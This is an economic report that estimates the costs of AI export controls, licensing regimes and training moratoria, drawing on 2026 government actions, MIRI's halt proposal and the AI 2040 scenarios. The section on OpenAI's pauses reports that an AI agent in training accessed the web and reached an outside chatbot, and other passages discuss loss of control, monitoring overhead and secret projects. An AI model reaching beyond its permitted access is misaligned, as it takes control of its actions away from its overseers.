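The lowest threshold would cover many companies that don't plan to train a frontier model, while the highest would cover only a few developers and cloud companies. If licensing applied to 90% of the $840 billion and every project lost 30 days, the idle equipment would cost about $22 billion a year, or 0.07% of American GDP. If it applied to 30%, the cost would be $7 billion. That $7 billion would fall to about $1.5 billion if companies could use the equipment during the wait for other work worth 80% as much.

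A limit on training runs is harder to apply than a limit on chips. The law firm Cravath points out that the FLOP used in training depend on the model's size and design, the type of data and the training method. A model that handles images and sound can need more FLOP than a text model without being more dangerous.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. If efficiency keeps rising about 3.5-fold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 8 × 10²⁴ the year after. To keep covering models of that capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold by about 70% a year.

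Repeatedly lowering the threshold would bring in steadily smaller companies, because computing power gets cheaper while training a given model takes less of it. With computing prices falling 30% a year, the two trends together would cut the cost of training a model from $100 million now to $20 million in a year and $4 million in two. To keep control of existing capabilities, a regulator would therefore end up licensing ordinary businesses. It could limit the number of licences by tracking only the newest capabilities and letting older ones spread.

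Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that regularly revises the threshold, lowering it when a broad set of tests shows that developers can reach the same performance with less compute. The European Commission can already update the FLOP thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. But frequent changes can also cost developers money, because a cluster planned below the threshold may need a licence by the time it opens.

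### American controls on model releases in 2026

The closest real test of licensing involved finished models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing (The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*).

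Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), legal commentators described the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

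At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. It had received approval for a broad release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government finished its review framework in August but hasn't published it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the lack of published criteria and deadlines. Without a deadline, waiting is more expensive, because a company can plan around a fixed 30-day review more easily than one of unknown length.

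A cluster licence can leave chips idle, and a refusal can prevent a whole series of future models. If the government instead reviews a model after training, the developer has already paid for that training, but its chips can keep serving customers with older models or train the next one. Blocking the new model's release deprives customers of it, but AI research continues.

The lost access had no measurable effect on programmers' output. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from developers who lost and then regained Fable 5 and from developers who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 throughout. Comparing the two groups on the same dates removed the effects of holidays and anything else that affected everyone. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 69.2% for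 Opus 4.8.

The result is good evidence that losing one model for 19 days does little harm when a close substitute is available. It is weaker evidence about the value of better models. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so developers had little time to change how they worked. Pull request counts are also a poor measure of the difficulty or value of the work. A licence that delayed every company's best models would leave customers with weaker substitutes, and the gap in quality would grow with the delay.

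Anthropic's lost sales were probably modest too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* gives its projected revenue for the second quarter as $10.9 billion, or $120 million a day. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, which uses data on business spending, found that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models in its first month back. If that share had applied during the withdrawal and customers had spent none of the money on Anthropic's other models, the company would have lost:

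19 days × $120 million × 11.4% = about $260 million

The actual loss was likely smaller, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and sales growth during the quarter could have added to the loss. Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies, which probably makes Fable 5's share too high.

The larger risk to Anthropic is that customers stop trusting that they will keep their access to American models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the withdrawal damaged that trust around the world. The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released a free model and advertised that customers could run it anywhere on their own hardware. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar government actions could seriously harm its reputation (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*,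 2026).

American businesses did not leave in large numbers. The share that paid for Anthropic's products rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in the July update of Ramp's index, according to *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open and Chinese models, and most of those also paid Anthropic or OpenAI. Foreign customers had more reason to leave because the order targeted them, but Ramp's data cover American companies.

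China began requiring a security assessment and filing for publicly released AI models well before the American controls, and developers must complete both before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. An industry can therefore grow fast under routine review, though the number of approvals doesn't show how long the process delayed the models.

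A bill before Congress from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, but wouldn't require the agency's approval (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026)). A company that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale. That minimum is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's daily revenue, so a developer in a hurry might prefer to pay it. Singapore's maximum penalty of 10% of annual local turnover would be a much stronger deterrent.

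## What a general moratorium would cost

Unlike a licensing system, a moratorium doesn't let developers go ahead once they have met certain conditions, and it could last for decades. Its cost depends largely on which activities have to stop, because people who already use AI would barely notice some halts, while others would harm them immediately.

### Four kinds of halt

A halt to frontier training stops only attempts to build models better than today's best. A cap on all large training runs imposes a fixed limit that may be far below the frontier, so it can also stop smaller companies from building models as good as those the leaders already have. Governments could instead halt chip production or ban new data centres.

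| | What stops | What continues | Compute during the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to frontier training | Training runs meant to beat the best existing models | Smaller runs and all use of existing models | Grows if companies keep buying chips |
| Cap on all large training | Every run above the limit | Runs below the limit and all use of existing models | Grows if companies keep buying chips |
| Halt to chip production | New chips for any purpose | Training and use on existing chips | Stops growing, then shrinks as chips fail |
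| Ban on new data centres | New buildings | Installing newer chips in existing buildings | Grows slowly |

An economic model by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, helps to compare them. A developer divides its compute between customers, research into better models, and safety research. The monthly value of its services is:

Value = √(model quality × compute serving customers)

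Quadrupling the compute therefore doubles the value. Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering. At full speed, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and model quality has risen tenfold. Compute doubles every six months, with 45% going to customers, 50% to research into better models and 5% to safety research. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which also proposed Plan A. The other inputs here are illustrative.

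The next table applies Gan's equations to different kinds of halt. Halting research frees all the compute for customers, while halting chip production keeps compute at its starting level.

| | Value of services after 12 months (start = 1) | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2.8 | 12.6 |
| Research halts, chip production continues | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Chip production halts, research continues | 1.2 | 1.8 |
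| Both halt | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A research halt makes customers better off for about the first 13 months, because they get the chips that researchers were using. After that, the missing improvements in quality outweigh the benefit of the extra chips. A halt to chip production more than halves the value of services within a year. A ban on new data centres would cost less, depending on how much computing power companies could add to their existing ones.

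### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a long halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until developers know how to make such AI safe, which could take decades.

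The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

These limits are very low. If an H100 chip costs $14,000 a year to own and reaches 40% of its rated speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.1 million. A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $11,000, which a university department could afford. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would therefore stop a start-up from training its own equivalent of either model, even though anyone can already download both.

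Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their rated speed, they would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and 18 days to complete one of 10²² FLOP. Many companies that only run finished models would have to move their chips or accept inspectors.

The agreement would also restrict research into more capable general models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year. At that rate, developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match a current model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four years. A cap on training alone would delay a given capability by several years, but adding a research ban could prevent developers from reaching it for as long as both lasted. The proposal would preserve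 some of the growth by exempting specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They don't estimate these costs.

### Cancelled investment and unpaid debts

A halt could hurt the economy within months, long before people miss the models it prevented, because some orders for data centres and their equipment make sense only if AI keeps improving. Furman estimates that the end of the AI boom would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year, which implies a loss of roughly $160 billion of output.

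The effect could be worse if AI companies couldn't pay for the computing power they have promised to buy. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. If its quarterly revenue stayed at the $10.9 billion projected for the second quarter, Anthropic would take almost 12 years to earn that much, even with no other expenses. It can meet the commitments only if revenue grows quickly or investors keep lending. If a halt prevented both, Anthropic might default, and its cloud suppliers could then struggle to repay what they had borrowed to build the data centres.

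The more investment that companies cancel during a moratorium, the more slowly AI recovers afterwards. If they keep buying chips to serve customers, the economic shock is small and they accumulate compute that can speed up research once the moratorium ends. If they cancel their orders, the shock is large and they have fewer extra chips for that research. An estimate that assumes both the full shock and a rapid recovery is therefore inconsistent.

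### A model of the stock market

In May 2026, a private investor published a model of how a pause would affect share prices. In the central case, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their previous pace. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half of what it would otherwise have been.

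| | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56% | −50% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34% | −24% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | −69% | −64% |
| Companies selling AI applications | $4 trillion | −44% | −34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12% | −1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

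Companies outside AI recover almost completely, partly because the pause reduces borrowing for data centres, which keeps interest rates in 2029 at about 7% instead of 11%.

The investor also tested how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| How much of economic growth depends on AI | −22.5% | −31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs | −22.2% | −31.2% |
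| How fast compute could grow without a pause (40% to 80% a year) | −24.1% | −30.8% |
| Pace of progress after the pause (75% to 30% of normal) | −24.5% | −30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one to four years) | −27.5% | −29.6% |
| How much easily automated work is left | −27.1% | −28.4% |

Changing the first two assumptions together widens the range to between −18.9% and −35.9%.

The length of the pause hardly affects the cost, because regulation keeps slowing progress after the pause ends. Most of the loss comes from slower progress in the 2030s. A pause that investors expected to end completely would probably do much less damage, but the model doesn't include that case.

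All these results also assume an extreme baseline in which, without a pause, economic growth rises to 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue reaches $200 trillion, more than six times current American GDP. The investor presents the 30% mainly as what markets might believe in 2028. If markets instead expected growth closer to the 3.5% that economists forecast even for rapid AI progress, shareholders would have much less to lose.

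The model's figures for lost value are also inconsistent. In the model, the pause removes AI revenue with a present value of $112 trillion, and this leads to a loss 7.5 times as large, $840 trillion, in the market value of AI companies. But those companies are worth only $37 trillion before the pause, and the whole S&P 500 loses only $20 trillion. The investor may have multiplied the lost revenue by a ratio of share price to annual revenue, which would count future years twice because the $112 trillion already includes them. The predicted share prices must come from some other step, so they are better treated as an informed guess about how investors would react than as a consequence of the lost revenue.

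A fall in share prices also does not reduce output by the same amount. If shareholders cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or 1.9% of American GDP. After the partial recovery in the model, the reduction would be about $380 billion. Both figures are too high for the United States alone, because foreigners own some of the shares. Investors who sold AI shares would also put some of the money into other companies, though workers and equipment would take longer to move.

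### How markets have reacted so far

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow work on the most powerful AI, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft expressed support. Nvidia's shares fell 3.15% on the next trading day, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*, while some other chipmakers recovered their losses within hours. If a pause would cut chipmakers' value by 56%, as in the investor's model, Nvidia's fall suggests that shareholders came to see a pause as about six percentage points more likely. This estimate is rough because Amodei proposed a slowdown, not a complete halt.

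Ordinary business news has moved the shares more. On 4 December, Nvidia fell nearly 8% and the S&P 500 fell 1.4% after reports that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets and that Nvidia might file its quarterly report late, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Investors this sensitive to a single customer's revenue would probably react strongly to a halt they believed governments would enforce.

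### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some of its own training twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. In September, an AI agent in training accessed the web and reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

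OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Every $10 billion of computing equipment left idle for two weeks would cost about $130 million, by the method section five uses for licensing delays. If OpenAI used the equipment for other work worth 80% as much, the cost would fall to $27 million. The safeguards it introduced will cost more over time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covers, and acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow its releases.

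The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training for a couple of weeks and then resume. They didn't noticeably reduce demand for chips, since Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was double what it was a year earlier.

OpenAI's pause is weak evidence of what a general moratorium would cost, because its customers kept their existing models and investors could expect training to resume. Its competitors also kept working. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Customers who wanted a better model could therefore buy one from another company, which would be impossible if every company had stopped.

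### What existing models could still add

Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms still make little use of AI. During a halt, these firms could keep reorganising work around existing models and building better software for them.

Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, proposes measuring the cost of a moratorium by how much lower growth would be after one year, or after five, than if frontier training had continued. The proposal assumes that everyone could download today's best models, and that teams could retrain them slightly each year, using perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute, and improve the tools and workflows around them without limit. Guthmann gives no estimate and knows of no good analysis of the question.

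The cost of a moratorium depends on how much growth AI would have added without one and how much existing models can still add. Suppose existing models can still raise output by 3% over ten years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is what Acemoglu's formula gives with two of its inputs doubled. If AI would have added one point a year without a moratorium, the moratorium lowers annual growth by 0.7 points. After five years, output is 3.4% lower than it would have been, compared with 4.8% lower if existing models added nothing. If AI would have added only 0.3 points a year, the moratorium does not reduce output during the first ten years.

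Robots could make the remaining gains much larger. Current models may already be able to control machines that do a fair share of manual work, in which case the problems left to solve are mostly ordinary engineering. But training robots also takes chips, partly because developers generate much of the training data in simulations. A halt to chip production would slow this work, and MIRI's cap could stop it if a general-purpose robot needed a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

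### Catching up after a halt

The compute overhang also reduces the cost of a temporary halt. In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. Compute quadruples during a 12-month halt, so research resumes at twice its original speed. The developer then completes the 18-month path in 11.2 months and finishes 5.2 months late instead of 12.

By Gan's equations, customers lose about a quarter of the value of services over two years if the halt comes at the start of the scenario and all compute goes to customers while it lasts. Over five years, they lose only about 2%, because services are worth far more in the later years, when compute has grown and the developer has caught up.

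This recovery uses the extra compute to advance AI as fast as possible. If the purpose of the halt is safety, the developer could use the compute for safety research instead. In Gan's main proposal, the developer first uses all its compute for safety research, then follows its original path of development, reaching each milestone late by the length of the halt. The cheapest version that meets Gan's limit on monthly risk halts development for 7.5 months and costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years' services. The probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI, is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

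If safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan's central estimate, meeting the limit requires a year-long halt and reduces services over five years by 13%. Customers receive no services for the first 30 months, because safety research uses all the compute that development doesn't need. The 75% risk estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, and many researchers put the risk far lower. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the model is more useful for comparing ways to use a pause than for predicting the risk.

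Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate during the halt. If companies stopped adding chips, a 12-month halt would delay AI by 12 months.

### The danger of stored compute

If chips kept accumulating during a halt, AI could progress faster once it ended, leaving less time to notice that something was going wrong. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause software progress in about 2030 but keep adding chips. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

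Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller effect. A 100-fold increase in compute speeds up research tenfold, so a year of progress would take five weeks. That is still much faster than a regulator could review new models.

A larger stock of chips would also make an agreement easier to break. Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that as compute grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier, and other governments have less time to respond. Better algorithms would add to the problem, because Plan A lets companies study methods they are not allowed to use, and a company that broke the rules could adopt all of them at once.

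As an alternative, Forethought suggests halting chip factory construction and compute growth while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they already had. The disadvantages are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that a large model whose reasoning people can read may be safer than a smaller, more efficient one whose reasoning they can't. Forethought leans towards this option but is not sure it is safer.

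Halting compute growth also costs customers much more at first than halting research. In the earlier table, services after a year were worth 3.0 times their starting value when only research stopped, but 1.2 times when only chip production stopped. Governments would therefore have to give up much of the cheap recovery, and some of the benefit of existing models, to avoid a dangerous restart.

### Would stopping AI stop most growth?

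Some critics of a pause argue that it would eventually halt most economic progress. AI that could replace human workers might raise growth tenfold and produce nearly all new inventions. Stopping its development would then be like stopping electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many and most others did not yet depend on it.

Whether this is true depends on how much AI would have added to output. The table assumes that everything else adds 2% a year and that a halt removes AI's whole contribution for 20 years.

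| What AI would add to annual growth | Share of all growth | Output after a 20-year halt, compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (Acemoglu's rate, continued for 20 years) | 5% | 2% lower |
| 1 point | 33% | 18% lower |
| 2.8 points (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) | 58% | 42% lower |
| 16 points (Korinek and Suh) | 89% | 95% lower |
| 28 points (GATE) | 93% | 99% lower |

AI accounts for most growth only in the bottom three rows. The losses in every row overstate the cost of MIRI's agreement, which would let existing models and specialised AI keep adding to output. In the comparison with electricity, such an agreement would have stopped anyone from building a better generator after 1880, but factories could have kept installing existing motors and adapting them to new machines.

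The bottom two rows, which imply the highest costs for a long halt, assume AI that can eventually do every task. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think a halt is necessary to prevent AI with roughly that level of capability, because they expect it to escape human control.

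## The three costs on one scale

Lost chip sales, idle clusters and AI models that never appear are hard to compare directly. A rough common measure is how much of AI's contribution to growth each policy removes. Suppose AI adds a percentage points to annual growth, and a policy cuts that contribution by a share s for D years. When the policy ends, output is below its baseline by about:

Loss = a × s × D per cent

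If AI adds one point a year and a policy removes half of it for two years, output ends up about 1% lower.

### The middle case

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | $30 trillion | Estimate of American GDP, rounded down from about $32 trillion |
| AI's contribution to growth (a) | 1.5 points a year | Estimate by Goldman Sachs |
| Length of the policy (D) | 2 years | Assumption |
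| Share lost to an export restriction (s) | 2% | Assumption |
| Share lost to licensing (s) | 10% | Assumption |
| Share lost to a moratorium (s) | 80% | Assumption |

The Goldman Sachs forecast dates from March 2023, according to Cunningham. Nobody has estimated the three shares, but other calculations show roughly what they imply.

At 2%, an export restriction costs the restricting country 0.06% of GDP. This is more than the lost profits of American suppliers since 1997 (0.02% to 0.03%) and less than the upper limit on lost business from the November remote-access rule (0.10% to 0.14%). Neither of these estimates of lost business includes the cost of slower AI progress. That cost could be negative, because American AI could speed up if the refused chips stayed in the United States.

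A 10% share for licensing corresponds to a review that adds about two weeks to the four months each model takes. An 80% share for a moratorium means existing models still add 0.3 points a year, as in the previous section's example.

The next table shows how much lower annual output is at the end of the second year.

| | AI adds 0.2 points a year | 1.5 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export restriction | $2.4 billion | $18 billion | $48 billion |
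| Licensing | $12 billion | $90 billion | $240 billion |
| Moratorium | $96 billion | $720 billion | $1.9 trillion |

Licensing costs five times as much as the export restriction, and the moratorium costs eight times as much as licensing. These ratios are the same in every column because all three losses are proportional to a. Readers can therefore rank the policies by cost without knowing how much AI will add to growth, but they can't tell whether a moratorium would cost $96 billion a year or $1.9 trillion.

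Some forecasts fall outside even that range. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15% a year. AI would add about 13 points to annual growth, and the formula gives a loss of 21% of output from a two-year moratorium. Compounding the growth properly gives 17%, so the formula is most accurate when AI's contribution is small. In the same paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point by 2030.

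The ratios also hold only if the shares stay fixed. If AI would have added only 0.2 points a year, existing models might supply all of it. Neither a moratorium nor a licence review would then cost much beyond paperwork and the shock of cancelled investment.

Official statistics could miss the smaller effects. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that American growth figures are about 0.3 points too low, because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. In the middle case, the export restriction lowers growth by 0.03 points a year, about a tenth of that error. Licensing lowers growth by 0.15 points, about half the error, and the moratorium lowers it by 1.2 points, about four times the error.

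The moratorium's total cost depends more on what happens after the two years than on the loss during them. The moratorium costs about $720 billion while it lasts. If developers then catch up over two more years, the total doubles to about $1.4 trillion. If they never catch up, output stays 2.4% lower, and the yearly loss grows with the economy at 3.5% a year (2% without AI, plus AI's 1.5 points). The following 20 years then add about $12 trillion at a 5% discount rate.

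### When the order changes

The ranking assumes that all three policies last equally long, which is unlikely. Governments usually intend a licensing law to be permanent and a moratorium to be temporary. A licensing system that removed 10% of AI's contribution every year would lower output by 2.4% after 16 years, as much as the two-year moratorium would.

**A very low threshold** could make licensing just as expensive in the short run. If a cap on training runs halved the pace of AI progress, s would be 50%, and licensing would cost $450 billion a year instead of $90 billion.

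Rules meant for large clusters might also have to cover home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments might have to act under Plan A, the proposed American-Chinese agreement, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. One buyer might then collect a dangerous amount of computing power unnoticed. Governments could limit consumer chips through tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI, or do both, and people who have never trained a model would bear part of the cost.

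**A leaky moratorium** costs less, but it would be as cheap as licensing only if the leak restored seven-eighths of the lost contribution. That could happen if one country halted alone and its companies rented better models from abroad. A worldwide halt would probably leak much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the other 1.5% restored the same share of the lost contribution, the annual cost would fall by about $11 billion. The hidden chips matter more for safety than for cost, although the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

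Retaliation would have to cost the restricting country $72 billion a year to make an export restriction as expensive as licensing. If manufacturing makes up a tenth of the economy, that is about 2.4% of manufacturing output. Losing every chip sale to China would not cost that much, since those sales contain about $38 billion of American value added. A long shortage of minerals that many factories need could, though companies found ways around some of China's 2024 ban on mineral exports.

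**Counting costs for the whole world** changes the ranking of the three policies most easily. If the controls halve Chinese developers' compute, Chinese AI falls about seven months behind, which is 29% of two years' progress. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in China's $20 trillion economy, this delay costs China about $175 billion a year. The combined Chinese and American loss, about $193 billion, is more than twice the American cost of licensing, though other countries may gain from the chips that China can't buy.

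But other countries use American AI, so licensing and a moratorium would harm them too. If each policy reduced output by the same percentage in every country, then in a world economy of about $120 trillion, licensing would cost $360 billion a year and a moratorium $2.9 trillion. Licensing would again be more expensive than the export restriction. The moratorium is the most expensive of the three in all these cases unless it leaks heavily or one of the other policies becomes much stricter or lasts much longer.

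### AI 2040: capped growth or a halt

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, compares a permit system with a near-total halt in much more detail. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its main path, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and the alternative is Plan S. Under Plan A, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

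| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Rapid self-improvement by AI, then all progress beyond the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s | The creation of new AI models |
| What continues | Production of chips and robots, up to a limit | Use of existing models, and new data centres to run them |
| How long it lasts | Until about 2040, or longer if safety research needs it | Unspecified |
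| Growth | 80–85% a year from about 2033 | Lower, with no published figure |

Growth under Plan A comes from adding AI workers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that AI could do any job as well as a top expert, and that companies could double the number of AI workers once or twice a year by building more chips and robots. At first there are too few to add much to total labour. Once they equal the human workforce, the next doubling raises total labour by 50%, the one after that by 67% and the third by 80%. If output grows as fast as labour and AI workers double once a year, the economy reaches the scenario's growth rate within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s.

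In the scenario, governments worry that such rapid change will destabilise the world, so they cap the production of robots and chips and let companies trade permits. Growth would be even faster without the cap. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

If the government sold all 80 million robot permits at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. As with cluster permits, this revenue is a transfer, not lost output. The scenario uses permit revenue for a "citizen's dividend", but summaries of its size differ. One gives $45,000 a person in 2032, while Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for large price falls. The permit price alone isn't enough to calculate the lost output.

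Monitoring is cheap by comparison. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. At current American spending of about $840 billion a year, that increase would be $0.8 billion to $8.4 billion a year.

The private investor who modelled how a pause would affect share prices thinks the growth figures are too high. The investor expects growth of 30% to 60% a year, under weaker restrictions than the AI Futures Project wants, and expects robot permits to cost more than $200,000. A higher permit price would mean the cap was holding back more output.

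Growth under Plan S would come from existing models. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI progress stopped today, the next 20 years would bring a change comparable to the internet. Semafor also says that current AI could support years of growth, provided companies keep adding data centres.

Suppose the economy grows 4% a year under Plan S, the halt. After seven years, it is 1.3 times its original size. Under Plan A, the permit system, seven years of 80% annual growth make it 61 times as large, so output under the halt is 98% lower. Even if Plan A brought only 30% annual growth, output under the halt would be 79% lower. The AI Futures Project and the investor therefore disagree greatly about growth, but both would rank the permit system far ahead of the halt on output.

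Both reach that ranking by assuming that AI can do nearly every job and that companies can build enormous numbers of robots. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, even with rapid AI progress. If that is right, Plan A's economy would grow no faster than the 4% assumed here for Plan S, and its permits would be worth very little.

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A for other reasons too. A halt would probably break down eventually, and a secret project could overtake public ones that stood still. Under Plan A, governments could let the public projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead. But in an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that Plan S might be better. Critics in the same discussion argued that restricting data centres won't be enough if researchers publish methods that let dangerous AI run on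 ordinary hardware. Banning publication would slow such discoveries, but Kokotajlo thinks it would also make the risks harder for the public to assess.

Another objection concerns the cost directly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan details how governments would monitor computing power but includes almost no procedures for deciding which uses to allow. Officials could turn Plan A into Plan S by refusing most uses.

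### What a lower risk is worth

A policy that reduces output can still be worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe less likely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much a society should be willing to pay for this. The American government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per head of about $86,000. If the danger would arrive within 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

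Jones then built a model with uncertain values for the size of the risk, its timing and how much spending would reduce it. In most cases, the best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. Gilson (2026) reports that the average across 10 million simulations was slightly more than 8%. The best amount was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was negligible or the spending did nothing to reduce it.

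Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to fight a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The comparison suits a moratorium well because most of the cost in both cases is lost economic activity. In the middle case, the two-year moratorium costs an average of 1.2% of GDP a year.

Jones's method also gives a break-even point for each policy, which is the smallest reduction in the risk of everyone's death that would justify the policy. It equals the policy's total cost divided by $3,400 trillion, the value of 340 million American lives at $10 million each. The 20-year totals again assume 3.5% growth and a 5% discount rate.

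| | Total cost if AI catches up at once | Risk reduction needed | Total cost if AI never catches up (20 years) | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export restriction | $18 billion | 0.0005 points | $330 billion | 0.01 points |
| Licensing | $90 billion | 0.003 points | $1.6 trillion | 0.05 points |
| Moratorium | $720 billion | 0.02 points | $13 trillion | 0.4 points |

By this standard, even a moratorium with permanent losses would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from, say, 5% to 4.5%. But nobody knows whether any of these policies would reduce the risk by that much, and a badly designed one could increase it. Even a worthwhile moratorium may not be the best choice, because it costs eight times as much as licensing. Licensing would provide more safety per dollar if it achieved more than an eighth of the moratorium's risk reduction.

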